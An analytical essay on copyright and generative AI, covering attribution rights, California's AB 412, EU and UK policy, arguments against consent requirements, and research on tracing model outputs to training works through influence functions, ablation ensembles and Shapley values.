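In 2023 the author Jane Friedman found several books for sale on Amazon under her name that she had not written. She needed no software to find them. According to a July 2025 draft of a law review article by Geddes, Amazon declined to remove the books because Friedman had not registered her name as a trademark. Amazon took them down after she went to the press.

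This shows that the premise about remedies is too strong, because knowledge did make a difference once publicity put pressure on the company. A more defensible claim is that knowledge without a remedy mainly helps people who can attract attention. Friedman could interest journalists in her case, but Varga, with 340 pictures worth half a cent each, probably could not.

In the published version of *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026), Katrina Geddes, a law professor at Ohio State University, suggests that the US Congress could create an attribution right specific to AI. It would require the metadata of an AI output, the information stored with the file, to disclose the copyrighted works in the model's training data. People who liked the style of a picture could then find the artists it came from, and perhaps commission them, but the right would not secure those artists' consent to training.

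Geddes offers this right to credit as an alternative to a broader law of infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria argued that a flood of AI-generated books could harm the market for an author's work even if none of them closely resembled it. Geddes fears that courts that followed this reasoning would treat competition itself as infringement, which would restrict human artists as well as AI companies. Credit would protect an artist's reputation while leaving others free to imitate her style.

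Some legal basis for credit already exists. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to claim authorship of their work. But *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States has no full statutory equivalent. Plaintiffs there rely on a rule against removing information such as an author's name from a work. To win, they must prove that the defendant knew or should have known that removing the name would help someone infringe copyright or hide the infringement.

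Geddes's draft explains the new right using the case of the South Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi. Three days after he died in October 2022, a developer called 5you released an image model trained on his drawings. A notice on each output could state that the model was trained on Kim's work and that he had not endorsed the picture.

The notice is easy to write because you used one artist's work. For a model trained on two billion images, a complete list would be too long for anyone to notice a particular name. Open-source software already has this problem, because its licences usually require credit for contributors and the notices can run to tens of thousands of pages. Geddes considers requiring credit only for anyone who supplied more than half of the training data. But then a chatbot could repeat a scholar's theory without naming her, since her articles would be a tiny fraction of its training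 data.

Crediting the sources of each output would solve that problem, but it requires influence attribution, which Geddes calls notoriously difficult. The right could work almost immediately for models trained on one artist, but for the largest models it would first require better tools.

An attribution right would also give Varga credit without asking whether she wanted her pictures in the model, and some of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed would refuse the credit as well. Congress may never enact such a right. In her draft, Geddes called a general federal attribution right unlikely in the current political climate, and her published proposal covers only AI.

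### Who settles a disputed score

Registries and automatic payments do not remove disputes. A self-executing contract will pay Varga for pictures that her former publisher owns. If Brandt thinks an attribution tool has undervalued his song, the contract will still pay him based on the tool's score. Somebody has to hear the objection, look at the evidence and, if necessary, reverse the payment.

Courts can do this, but they cost too much for most claims. No lawyer would take on a case over Varga's $1.70. A content publisher told Bennett and colleagues that it "shouldn't require a team of lawyers" to establish that a developer had taken someone's work. The practical argument for an ombudsman is that one could decide small cases cheaply and publish the reasons, so that decisions in similar cases could draw on them.

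The body need not be part of the state. The Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, has long decided who receives writing credit for a film. The first writer of an original screenplay gets a credit if he or she contributed more than 33 per cent of the final shooting script. Because this threshold is set in advance, an estimate of the writer's share only has to be precise enough to show whether it exceeds 33 per cent. A dispute over whether the share was 50 or 60 per cent does not affect the writer's right to a credit. Attribution scores need the same kind of rule before anyone can safely use them to decide payments.

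### Law without working tools

Legislation can also fail for lack of tools, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge. They cite critics who call the EU's approach a case of the "tail wagging the dog" because lawmakers acted without enough study of the technologies needed to apply the rules. As a result, national courts still disagree about which ways of opting in or out are valid. If one court accepts a refusal and another rejects it, neither the rightsholder nor the developer can tell whether the refusal counts.

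The criticism is a good reply to anyone who thinks a statute is enough, but it does not show that tools are enough, and the five premises claim only that law and institutions are necessary. The criticism does affect which laws are worth passing first, because some legal duties need more technology than others. A developer can use ordinary software to record where it obtained its files, and an ombudsman needs no software to decide who owns a drawing of a fox. A law that required royalties in proportion to influence, or the removal of one artist's work from a trained model, would depend on methods that researchers have not yet made reliable at scale.

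The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training content falls somewhere between these. A general summary is feasible, but Geddes notes that listing even the title, author and date of billions of scraped works would take enormous resources.

Bennett and colleagues want the technology and the law to develop together. They propose simulating marketplaces with creators and developers, then running larger trials under different sets of rules, so that lawmakers can see which rules work before applying them generally.

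The British government has chosen to wait. Its consultation on copyright and AI drew 11,520 responses, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, examines transparency, technical standards and the options for reform. But Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, says the government dropped all of its options so that it could watch litigation, the economy and other countries' rules.

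The House of Lords had called a week earlier for a licensing-based system with mandatory transparency about training content. HSF Kramer's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* found little as concrete in the government's report. By waiting, the government avoids the mistake that critics see in the EU, but it may also delay the tools. Bennett and colleagues had argued that government support for a framework would give technology companies a reason to work with rightsholders on solutions, and warned that developers might hold back from the UK while the government did nothing.

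## The case against requiring consent or tracing

Opponents of new duties on developers agree with Bennett and colleagues that attribution tools settle little by themselves. They conclude that lawmakers should not make training depend on consent at all, whereas Bennett and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should build rules around the tools.

Opponents of requiring consent or tracing make three arguments, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others. The first is that learning from published works is lawful, or should be. The second is that nobody can trace every work in a large training set, so a duty to trace them would favour the companies with the most lawyers. The third is that copyright is a poor way to protect creators' livelihoods, whatever the courts decide about training.

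### Learning from published works

Copyright protects an author's expression, but not facts, ideas or style. Developers argue that they copy a novel during training only to extract patterns of language, which is a different purpose from entertaining a reader. If the model later reproduces a passage, the novelist can still sue over that output. In a letter to California legislators, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a US group that campaigns for civil liberties online, compares training with search engines and plagiarism detectors, which courts have allowed to use copyrighted material without permission.

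American courts ask whether a use is "transformative", which roughly means that it gives the material a new purpose or character. *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of a bill, describes how judges have applied that test to AI training. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup called the training of language models "quintessentially transformative", though Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over its pirated library. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, but stressed that the 13 authors had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books were diluting the market for theirs. He expected plaintiffs with better evidence to win often. He also thought that training for a nonprofit purpose such as medical research might be fair even if authors lost some sales.

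Ross Intelligence's purpose was much closer to that of the work it copied. Ross had asked to license Westlaw's content, and Westlaw refused. Ross then bought legal memos built from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and used them to train a competing product. The appeals court called this an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

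Rightsholders reply that training is not transformative. In the consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) also argued in a brief that developers damage an existing market in AI training licences when they take works for free. But the argument about lost fees can become circular, because a rightsholder loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, and the court has to decide whether it did.

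*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported on 5 November that US courts had still not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association CCIA, calls the OpenAI litigation the most important opportunity to resolve the issue. The EU's Court of Justice may also leave the question open if it follows its Advocate General in the Like Company case.

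The claim that training is lawful in the United States is partly a prediction, and evidence about lost sales could decide many of the cases. The claim that it should be lawful is harder to test. Its supporters often compare a model to a person who learns by reading. Critics answer that no person can read millions of books or produce imitations at that scale. Both sides have their facts right but disagree about how much the difference in scale should matter, which is a question of values.

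### What it would cost to ask first

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) makes an economic argument for letting developers train on data unless someone objects. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published the brief in September, and Meta, the defendant in *Kadrey*, funded the research.

Biga, who teaches at Krakow University of Economics, estimates that AI could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035 if the law placed no restrictions on text and data mining. An opt-out rule like the present one would keep €942 billion of that (79 per cent) and lose €258 billion. He also estimates that an opt-out rule would add €942 billion more than an opt-in rule, which is consistent only if an opt-in rule would keep none of the €1.2 trillion. The result therefore depends heavily on how much asking for consent first would slow AI development. Meta has an obvious interest in the answer, so someone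 without that interest should test the assumption.

Biga expects a severe slowdown because developers would have to negotiate with many owners, each of whom could refuse. Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource goes to waste because too many people can veto its use. Companies might also move to countries with looser rules, and a change in the law would devalue investments made under the current law. He lists a presumption of use as another major barrier to data. This legal rule treats a work as used in training unless the developer shows otherwise.

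The comparison with an anticommons exaggerates each owner's power. One landowner who refuses to sell can stop a railway, but if Varga refuses, a developer loses 340 pictures out of two billion. The cost of finding and asking everyone is a more serious problem, which Balan and colleagues hope to solve with automatic licences. Evidence could show whether they can, and how many companies would really leave Europe.

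Even an accurate estimate would not settle who receives the money or whether it is right to use people's work without asking them. Biga acknowledges that every rule trades benefits to developers against benefits to rightsholders, and asks whether stronger protection for creators is worth the lost growth. Someone who thinks creators are entitled to refuse even when refusal reduces growth will say yes, and a GDP forecast cannot refute that view. Biga himself wants the EU to keep its opt-out rule, which lets rightsholders refuse, and to standardise the machine-readable signals that make it work.

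### California's A.B. 412

California's Assembly Bill 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, is a good test of the claim that developers cannot meet tracing duties. It would have let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained a generative model on their works, provided they had registered those works with the US Copyright Office. It also covered sound recordings from before February 1972. It would not have required developers to get consent or pay anyone.

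According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the bill's 28 May 2026 version would have required developers not only to answer questions but also to document every registered work they knew they had used and make reasonable efforts to identify the others and their owners.

EFF called this "effectively impossible". The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works that a developer could check its data against. A photographer may register many pictures as a group, with little information about each one, and an owner may register a work after the developer has already checked. *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (Mullin, 2026) adds that software companies can register code without revealing it to the public. EFF also expected the duty to entrench the largest companies,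 because they can afford compliance staff and independent programmers who modify existing models cannot.

One supporter, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.ai, replied that ordinary data management would produce the documentation as a by-product. That may be true of a list of files, but such a list does not show who owns the files or which are registered, so EFF's main objection stands.

Bauer-Kahan replied more effectively by changing the bill. At a hearing on 8 June, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), she accepted amendments that removed the catalogue. The last text, in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), differs considerably from the version EFF attacked.

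| | Version of 28 May 2026 | Version of 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of registered works | Required | Not required |
| Requests from owners | Developer must answer within 30 days | Developer must answer within 30 days |
| Search method | Developer compares fingerprints that the owner supplies | Developer chooses a method that can find altered copies |
| Models covered | Any generative model that Californians can use, with some exemptions | Only models in actual or reasonably foreseeable commercial use, with the same exemptions |
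| Time to correct a violation before a lawsuit | None | 30 days from the owner's notice |

With these changes, a developer would no longer need a list of everything the Copyright Office had registered. An owner would supply a work's registration number, and the developer would search its own files for that work. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who builds tools to protect artists from AI imitation, told the senators that the basic algorithm for finding near-identical files dates from 1993 and that storage companies sell products that use it. Bauer-Kahan described an earlier hearing where a nonprofit searched public training datasets live and found matches instantly. The results of a file search are also much easier to interpret than those of a membership test.

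Some technical objections still apply after the change. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that any search loose enough to catch altered copies will also produce false matches. Industry groups told the Senate privacy committee that developers clean and divide their data before training, so a file in the collection may never have been used to train the model. These are good reasons to treat a match as the start of an inquiry, but they would not prevent a developer from answering a request.

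The bill also didn't require owners to send a copy of the work in a form suitable for training, so a developer might have had a registration number but nothing to compare with its files. The developer could have asked for other information it reasonably needed, perhaps a fingerprint, but the bill didn't specify what.

The effect on small companies is harder to judge. Chudi Iregbulem, who runs a three-person music app, told the hearing that he would have to document every song his 10,000 users had ever played. The amendments removed that duty, and the bill probably did not cover his app anyway, because it recommends music but doesn't generate any. A small company that did train a commercial generative model would still have had to search its datasets and answer each owner within a month. Each day of delay after that could have cost $1,000, so a developer that answered Varga 40 days late could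 have owed her $40,000. Under the final version, it could have avoided the penalty by answering within 30 days of her notice.

EFF also argued that owners did not need the bill, because they had already filed more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee answered that a lawsuit was the only way to discover whether a developer had used a particular work, and that many artists could not afford one. This is a strong factual reply, because a count of lawsuits leaves out everyone who could not afford to sue. It is a question of values whether artists should have a right to know about uses that turn out to be lawful. Bauer-Kahan thought they should, while EFF thought the bill treated training as infringement before the courts had decided.

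The opponents' last legal objection was that federal copyright law overrides a state rule of this kind. The committee's staff thought the bill probably avoided a direct conflict, because it did not let owners prevent training or charge for it. They could not predict whether a court would still find that the bill obstructed Congress's purposes.

The California Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). EFF and Creative Commons were on the published list of opponents for the second committee vote. On 13 August, the appropriations committee held the bill back from the full Senate (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results*, 2026). The legislative session has since ended (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), so supporters would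 have to introduce a new bill.

### Credit during training

A.B. 412 concerned only the material used to train a model. The objection that tracing is impossible is stronger when someone wants to know which works influenced an output. On 5 February 2026, Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, held a workshop on how AI systems should give credit. It invited authors and their representatives, copyright experts and people who work closely with AI companies.

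Participants repeatedly said that forcing attribution at the training stage would be a dead end. They wanted solutions at the inference stage, when a finished model produces an answer. In their account, the organisers call estimates of training influence a "fuzzy, reverse-engineered guess". They also warn that if lawsuits over missing author information routinely reach the expensive stages, only large AI companies will be able to afford them.

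A single anecdote from the workshop suggests that attribution can harm the people it is meant to help. Researchers trained a model on Icelandic works without removing the authors' names, and it became very good at imitating particular authors' styles, which those authors did not want. The result is plausible, because a model that links a name to a style can reproduce that style when a user types the name. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping names in a record separate from the training text, so the risk does not justify failing to record sources.

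The workshop did not reject credit. Authors Alliance considers attribution essential for checking information and for academic careers, and wants authors and academics to help write voluntary standards. The doubts about influence estimates are technical, and better methods could reduce them, but they would not settle whether credit should be voluntary.

### Protecting livelihoods without copyright

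In *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, Mantegna argues that copyright may fail creators even if courts extend it to cover training. Mantegna agrees that AI companies have appropriated creative work unethically and that its creators should be paid, but disagrees about how to get them paid.

Copyright lawsuits are slow and expensive, so they tend to pit technology companies against large publishers, studios or labels. If the publishers and labels win, they may keep the money. In countries that give authors a right to credit, employers often get around it through contracts. Mantegna also thinks it would be unfair to pay illustrators for their part in training while ignoring the workers who label data and moderate content. Stronger copyright could narrow fair use and so hurt the creative industries it was supposed to protect. Mantegna calls this "ouroboros copyright", after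 the snake that eats its own tail.

The musicians' lawsuit against Universal and Warner supports the worry about intermediaries. But if the labels had no right to charge for AI use, the musicians would have no licence money to claim a share of. A better contract could fix how the money is divided, and Stim's rule that each creator must approve the use of a work shows that an intermediary can give creators more control. Published payment records could help show how much licence revenue reaches the people who made the work.

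Mantegna names several alternatives, including taxation, culture funds and a universal basic income, but leaves the details for later work. A tax on AI companies could support illustrators without anyone tracing a picture or deciding whether training was fair use. A legislature would still have to pass it, and somebody would have to decide who qualified. It would also pay people without giving them a say in whether their work was used. The product designer in Kyi and colleagues' study who feared far-right uses of his work might receive a payment, but he still could not keep that work out of the model.

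## Can an output be traced to a particular work or artist?

Unlike a tax on AI companies, royalties weighted by influence and credit lines naming the artists behind an output require someone to trace each output to its sources. The organisers of the Authors Alliance workshop dismissed this tracing, called influence attribution, as guesswork. Experiments published since then largely support them for a single work or artist in a large training set, but are more encouraging about larger groups of works.

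For Ines Varga, the question is whether a model trained without her 400 images would have produced a noticeably different fox in a raincoat from the same prompt and random noise.

### Three ways to estimate influence

Similarity search takes the least computation. A program compares the generated fox with every training picture and credits the closest match. It can compare them pixel by pixel or through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that pictures with similar content get similar numbers. This requires a copy of the training data but no access to the model's weights. However, a picture can resemble the fox without having influenced it, and the search always returns a closest match, even a poor one.

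Gradient-based estimates look inside the model. Training on a picture pushes the weights in a particular direction, called the gradient. If the push from one of Varga's pictures would also reduce the model's error on the generated fox, the method counts her picture as influential. Influence functions, the best-known version, add a correction for how far the weights would really move:

influence ≈ g(fox)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(training picture)

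Here g is the gradient for each picture, and H is a matrix that describes how the training error curves around the model's final weights. For a model with billions of weights, H has billions of rows and columns, so every practical method approximates it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with neural networks.

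*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* points out that most gradient-based methods for diffusion models estimate a picture's effect on the training error, whereas an artist wants to know its effect on the images the model generates. Theory has also been a poor guide to which approximations work. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* reports that methods using design choices with no theoretical justification beat earlier methods by a large margin.

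TRAK is a fast method for making such estimates. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that it can separate highly influential training examples from weakly influential ones but can get the exact ranking badly wrong. Their main proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples. If the result holds more widely, TRAK could help draw up a shortlist of contributors, but dividing 100 euros among them would require finer distinctions than it can reliably make.

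The most direct test, called leave-one-out, is to retrain the model without the work. But training involves chance, so two models can differ even when they are trained on the same data. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 short texts, one at a time, from a training set of 1,024. Repeating the experiment with 50 random seeds to average out these chance differences took 2,550 training runs on a small language model.

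Unlearning can approximate retraining with less computation. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fully trained image model, makes it unlearn one group of pictures, such as an artistic style, and measures how much worse the altered model accounts for the generated picture. On a standard collection of small photographs, this was about 100 times faster than retraining and identified the main contributing group more reliably than similarity search did. In the Stable Diffusion tests, however, groups were removed only from a later round of training, so whatever the model had learned earlier remained.

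### Building a model with removable parts

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, remove data completely without retraining. They use ablation, a technique they introduced in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They train several independent components, each on a different part of the data, and average the components' predictions at every step of generating a picture. To remove a work's influence, they switch off every component trained on it.

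It is hard to do this without also losing everyone else's work. With six artists and four components, A to D, the solution is to give each artist a different pair.

| Artist | Components trained on the artist's work | Components left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | C and D |
| 2 | A and C | B and D |
| 3 | A and D | B and C |
| 4 | B and C | A and D |
| 5 | B and D | A and C |
| 6 | C and D | A and B |

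Removing artist 1 leaves components C and D. C still carries the influence of artists 2, 4 and 6, and D carries that of artists 3, 5 and 6, so the remaining model has learned from every artist except artist 1. The same holds for removing any other artist, because no two artists share the same pair of components.

A removable unit can be a single picture, all the pictures of one person, or everything by one artist. The number of possible units grows quickly with the number of components. If each unit is assigned to half of n components, there are n choose n/2 possible assignments, so four components allow six units and 20 would allow 184,756. Ordinary leave-one-out retraining would need a new model for every unit.

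Dai and Gifford use these removals to calculate a **counterfactual radius**, the largest change in an output that leaving out any single unit of training data can cause. If y is the original picture, yᵢ is the picture generated without unit i, and d is a measure of the distance between two pictures, then:

counterfactual radius of y = the largest value of d(y, yᵢ) over all units i

Suppose removing each of the six artists in turn changes the fox by 2, 1, 3, 1, 9 and 2. The radius is 9, and artist 5 clearly mattered. If removing artist 5 had changed the fox by only 2, the radius would be 3 and nobody would stand out. A small radius therefore means that no single artist had a large effect.

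### How influence fades as the training set grows

Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public datasets of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects, faces and art. They generated 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble and calculated each picture's radius. They measured distance both by comparing pixels and by comparing embeddings, which reflect what a picture shows.

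The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law:

average radius ≈ a × N⁻ᵇ

N is the number of training images, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in training data shrinks the radius by the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this effect attribution decay. The curve fit well for pixel distance, explaining 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), and less well for embeddings, explaining 59% (R² = 0.59).

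Each unit was a single image in 16 ensembles, a person in six, and an artist in two. For all three kinds of unit, the radius was significantly smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest. Dai and Gifford conclude that with enough data it becomes infeasible to attribute generated artwork to the artists a model learned from.

They tested several other explanations. Removing a picture from a larger dataset might matter less simply because each picture is a smaller share of the whole. To check this, they divided a dataset of digits into 96 units and kept that number fixed while adding images, and the radius still fell. It also fell when ensembles of different sizes made the same number of passes over their data, and when the models generated faces from text prompts.

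Dai and Gifford's most important check was of ablation itself. They trained ordinary diffusion models on 256 and 1,024 images of digits, then trained a new model without each image in turn. This required 1,282 models in all. The radius again fell as the dataset grew.

The check matters because, as *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) notes, switching components off leaves a smaller ensemble than one rebuilt without the missing artist. In the four-component example, half the ensemble disappears, and that loss may cause some of the change in the picture. The effect of losing components could itself shrink as they train on more data and come to agree with one another, which would look like attribution decay. The retrained models avoid this problem, but only for very small datasets.

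Even a picture called "unattributable" has usually changed slightly. Dai and Gifford looked for pictures that did not change at all by training an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (about 0.4 per cent) had a radius of exactly zero. For most pictures, someone has to decide how small a change to ignore, because the definition of the radius does not set a threshold.

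### When the closest match is the wrong one

Ablation can also check the results of similarity search. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed all of Campin's work, the picture changed substantially. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*. Removing all of Jones's work left that picture largely unchanged, so his paintings were not necessary to produce it.

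To measure how often this happens, Dai and Gifford remove the artist of the closest match from the training data, generate the picture again and repeat the search. If the search still picks that artist, the match was false. Random disturbances can also change the closest match, so they remove artists at random to see how often that happens.

If the closest match stays the same in 72 of 100 cases after researchers remove the matched artist, and in 90 of 100 after they remove a random one, the estimated false attribution rate is 0.72 / 0.90, or 80 per cent. Dividing by 0.90 corrects for false matches that a random disturbance would have hidden.

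Among the 24 ensembles, those with more training data had a higher rate. The researchers then trained two series of 62 ensembles, one on digits and one on clothing, and generated 1,024 pictures from each ensemble. In both series, the rate rose almost without interruption as the training set grew.

In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than 20 years, advises creators to stop building cases on resemblance. This is good advice for ordinary outputs, because even the most similar of 50,000 pictures may not look much like the output. But it goes too far for near-identical copies. If a model reproduces Varga's fox almost line for line, coincidence is a poor explanation, even if the model learned the picture from a fan's repost.

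Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which a model trained on about a billion images generated near-copies of training pictures at a rate of around one in a million. At that rate, a service that generated ten million pictures a day would produce about ten near-copies. So a small average radius across many outputs does not show that a particular output is untraceable.

### How far the finding reaches

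Dai and Gifford tested whether one unit of the training data had made a difference to an output. They knew exactly which pictures they had used, and did not test whether an outsider could identify them. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* nevertheless reported the study under a headline that called such proof impossible.

The study's largest training set is also about 12,000 times smaller than the two billion images used to train Stable Diffusion. The power law suggests that the radius would be even smaller at that scale, but nobody has measured it. The finding about artists comes from only two ensembles. The prompted models generated faces or digits, so the study does not show what happens when a user asks for a picture "in the style of Ines Varga".

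For *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, researchers at Sony kept an existing image model fixed and trained a separate add-on for each of nine invented sources (four artists and five characters). To remove a source, they discarded its add-on and recombined the rest by a fixed rule. In every case they tested, the result was identical to a model built without that source from the start.

When the researchers removed the add-on for a character named in the prompt, the character disappeared from every picture, according to an automated evaluation. When they removed an artist who covered the prompt's subject, another artist who covered it usually took that artist's place. A publisher with a distinctive character may therefore be able to trace its influence where an illustrator of popular subjects cannot. But the method only works for models built with these add-ons, and it cannot remove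 anything the original model had already learned.

### When no single work was necessary

Dai holds that the training works matter even when the radius is small. He told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that if someone took out every artwork, "obviously the model wouldn't exist".

Suppose Varga and two other illustrators, Lind and Okafor, have all drawn foxes in raincoats, and any one portfolio would be enough for the model to produce the fox. If the developer leaves out Varga's pictures, the model still produces the fox, so a leave-one-out test gives her a score of zero. Lind and Okafor score zero for the same reason. Yet if the developer left out all three portfolios, the model would not produce the fox. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a well-known difficulty for theories that define a cause as something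 without which the effect would not have happened.

The **Shapley value**, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, instead gives each of the three illustrators a third of the credit. It adds the sources one at a time, records how much each contributes when added, and averages those contributions over every possible order. Whichever illustrator is added first makes the fox possible, and the other two contribute nothing. Each illustrator comes first in two of the six possible orders.

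The two methods also disagree when sources depend on one another.

| What the model needs to produce the picture | Leave-one-out scores (Varga, Lind, Okafor) | Shapley values (Varga, Lind, Okafor) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Varga, plus either Lind or Okafor | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The middle case resembles a prompt that needs one named character and either of two suitable artists. Leave-one-out gives both artists a score of zero, although the picture needs at least one of them. When the picture needs all three sources, the leave-one-out scores add up to three times the picture's value, so they cannot serve directly as shares of a payment.

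The Sony researchers deliberately produced this kind of redundancy by adding near-duplicates, or twins, of two characters. With all the sources present, the automated judge recognised the named character in 75 per cent of pictures. Removing one twin or the other changed the figure to 73 or 76 per cent, and removing both reduced it to zero.

In the same experiment, the result depended on what was measured. The researchers also kept a generated picture fixed and measured how much the model's error on it rose. Removing one twin raised the error by 4.7 or 4.6 thousandths, depending on the twin, and removing both raised it by 13. Removing one twin at a time therefore revealed some influence on this measure, but the two increases add up to only 9.3 of the 13 thousandths. A Shapley split would give each twin about 6.5.

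Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the result for every possible combination of sources. There are eight combinations for three illustrators and 512 for nine sources, but about 10²²⁴ for the 744 artists in one of Dai and Gifford's ensembles. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but they need to retrain an ordinary model for each combination in the sample.

The values also depend on what counts as one source. If Varga registers half her foxes under a second name, and either half is still enough to produce the picture, there are four sufficient sources instead of three. Each receives a quarter of the money, so Varga collects half instead of a third. Some authority would have to stop people from splitting their portfolios to collect more.

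Even an accurately calculated share can be too small to pay out. *ARTificial* argues against crediting everyone whose work was in a dataset like Stable Diffusion's, because one picture could then be attributed to 5.85 billion copyright interests.

Tracing outputs to larger groups is more practical. Dai and Gifford note that attributing an output to the whole training set would always be correct but useless. They do not settle whether outputs could be traced to some grouping between a single artist and the whole dataset. GUDA's tests on artistic styles suggest that this is possible for some groups, at least for data added in a later round of training. A royalty for "ink and watercolour animals" would still need another rule to divide it among the illustrators.

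### Comparable tests on language models

Dai and Gifford suspect that their finding extends beyond images. They conjecture that influence fades because large datasets contain the same useful features many times, which would also be true of text. If so, removing duplicates from a dataset might make outputs easier to attribute.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models on Wikipedia with and without whole groups of sentences that supported particular facts, such as the sentences mentioning both Warsaw and Poland. On the 3,221 facts with enough support in the data, accuracy was 20.5 per cent with the sentences and 3.2 percentage points lower without them.

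The net change was small because larger losses and gains mostly offset each other. The filtered model failed on 261 facts that the full model had learned, or about 40 per cent of the full model's total. But it learned others that the full model had not, partly because the filter also removed wrong answers that had competed with the right ones. The filtered model still learned most of the full model's facts without the sentences that most directly supported them, although the filter may have missed some phrasings.

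A test of grammar gave a clearer result. It covered words such as "anymore", which normally appear only in negative sentences. A model trained on 5.6 billion words and word pieces chose the correct sentence 86 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent after the researchers removed the relevant examples from its training data. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Removing a large enough group of examples can therefore have an obvious effect, even if removing any single sentence would not.

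The researchers then checked whether gradient-based methods could find the relevant sentences. For facts learned from Wikipedia, at most 26 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences counted as direct support, which required both linked names to appear. Many of the others mentioned only one name and may still have helped the model. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation or blame.

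Repetition is one cause of these errors. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, a more elaborate influence function, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

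Some of that failure was avoidable, because the methods averaged the evidence over whole documents when only a few words in each one carried the fact. When Yu and colleagues changed how the methods measured error and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. But an invented fact is an easy case because researchers can list every document that contains it, which nobody can do for a novelist's style. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) finds that stylistic influence is typically spread over many training texts.

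The result can also depend on who chooses the method. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven language models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026). Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately well about which training documents mattered, but agreement was much weaker between methods that used different kinds. In a royalty dispute, each side could pick a respectable method that favoured it, unless the contract had already named one.

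### Does an untraceable output disprove access?

Dai and Gifford suggest that their finding could help developers in court. When a rightsholder has no direct proof of copying, an American court can infer it from similarity between the two works and the defendant's access to the original. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". If the model would have drawn the same fox without Varga's pictures, the developer can argue that the fox did not come from her.

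They support the point with a guide to clean-room procedures, in which engineers write a program without seeing a competitor's code. The comparison is imperfect because the model, unlike those engineers, did train on the work in question, Varga's pictures. The ablated model shows that a developer could have obtained the fox without her work, which is some evidence that the resemblance has another explanation, but it does not show that the developer lacked access to her work.

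The test could even help Varga prove access, because the developer must find her pictures in its training data before it can leave them out, and finding them would confirm that it had copied them. If they were never in the data, the developer can say so and doesn't need ablation.

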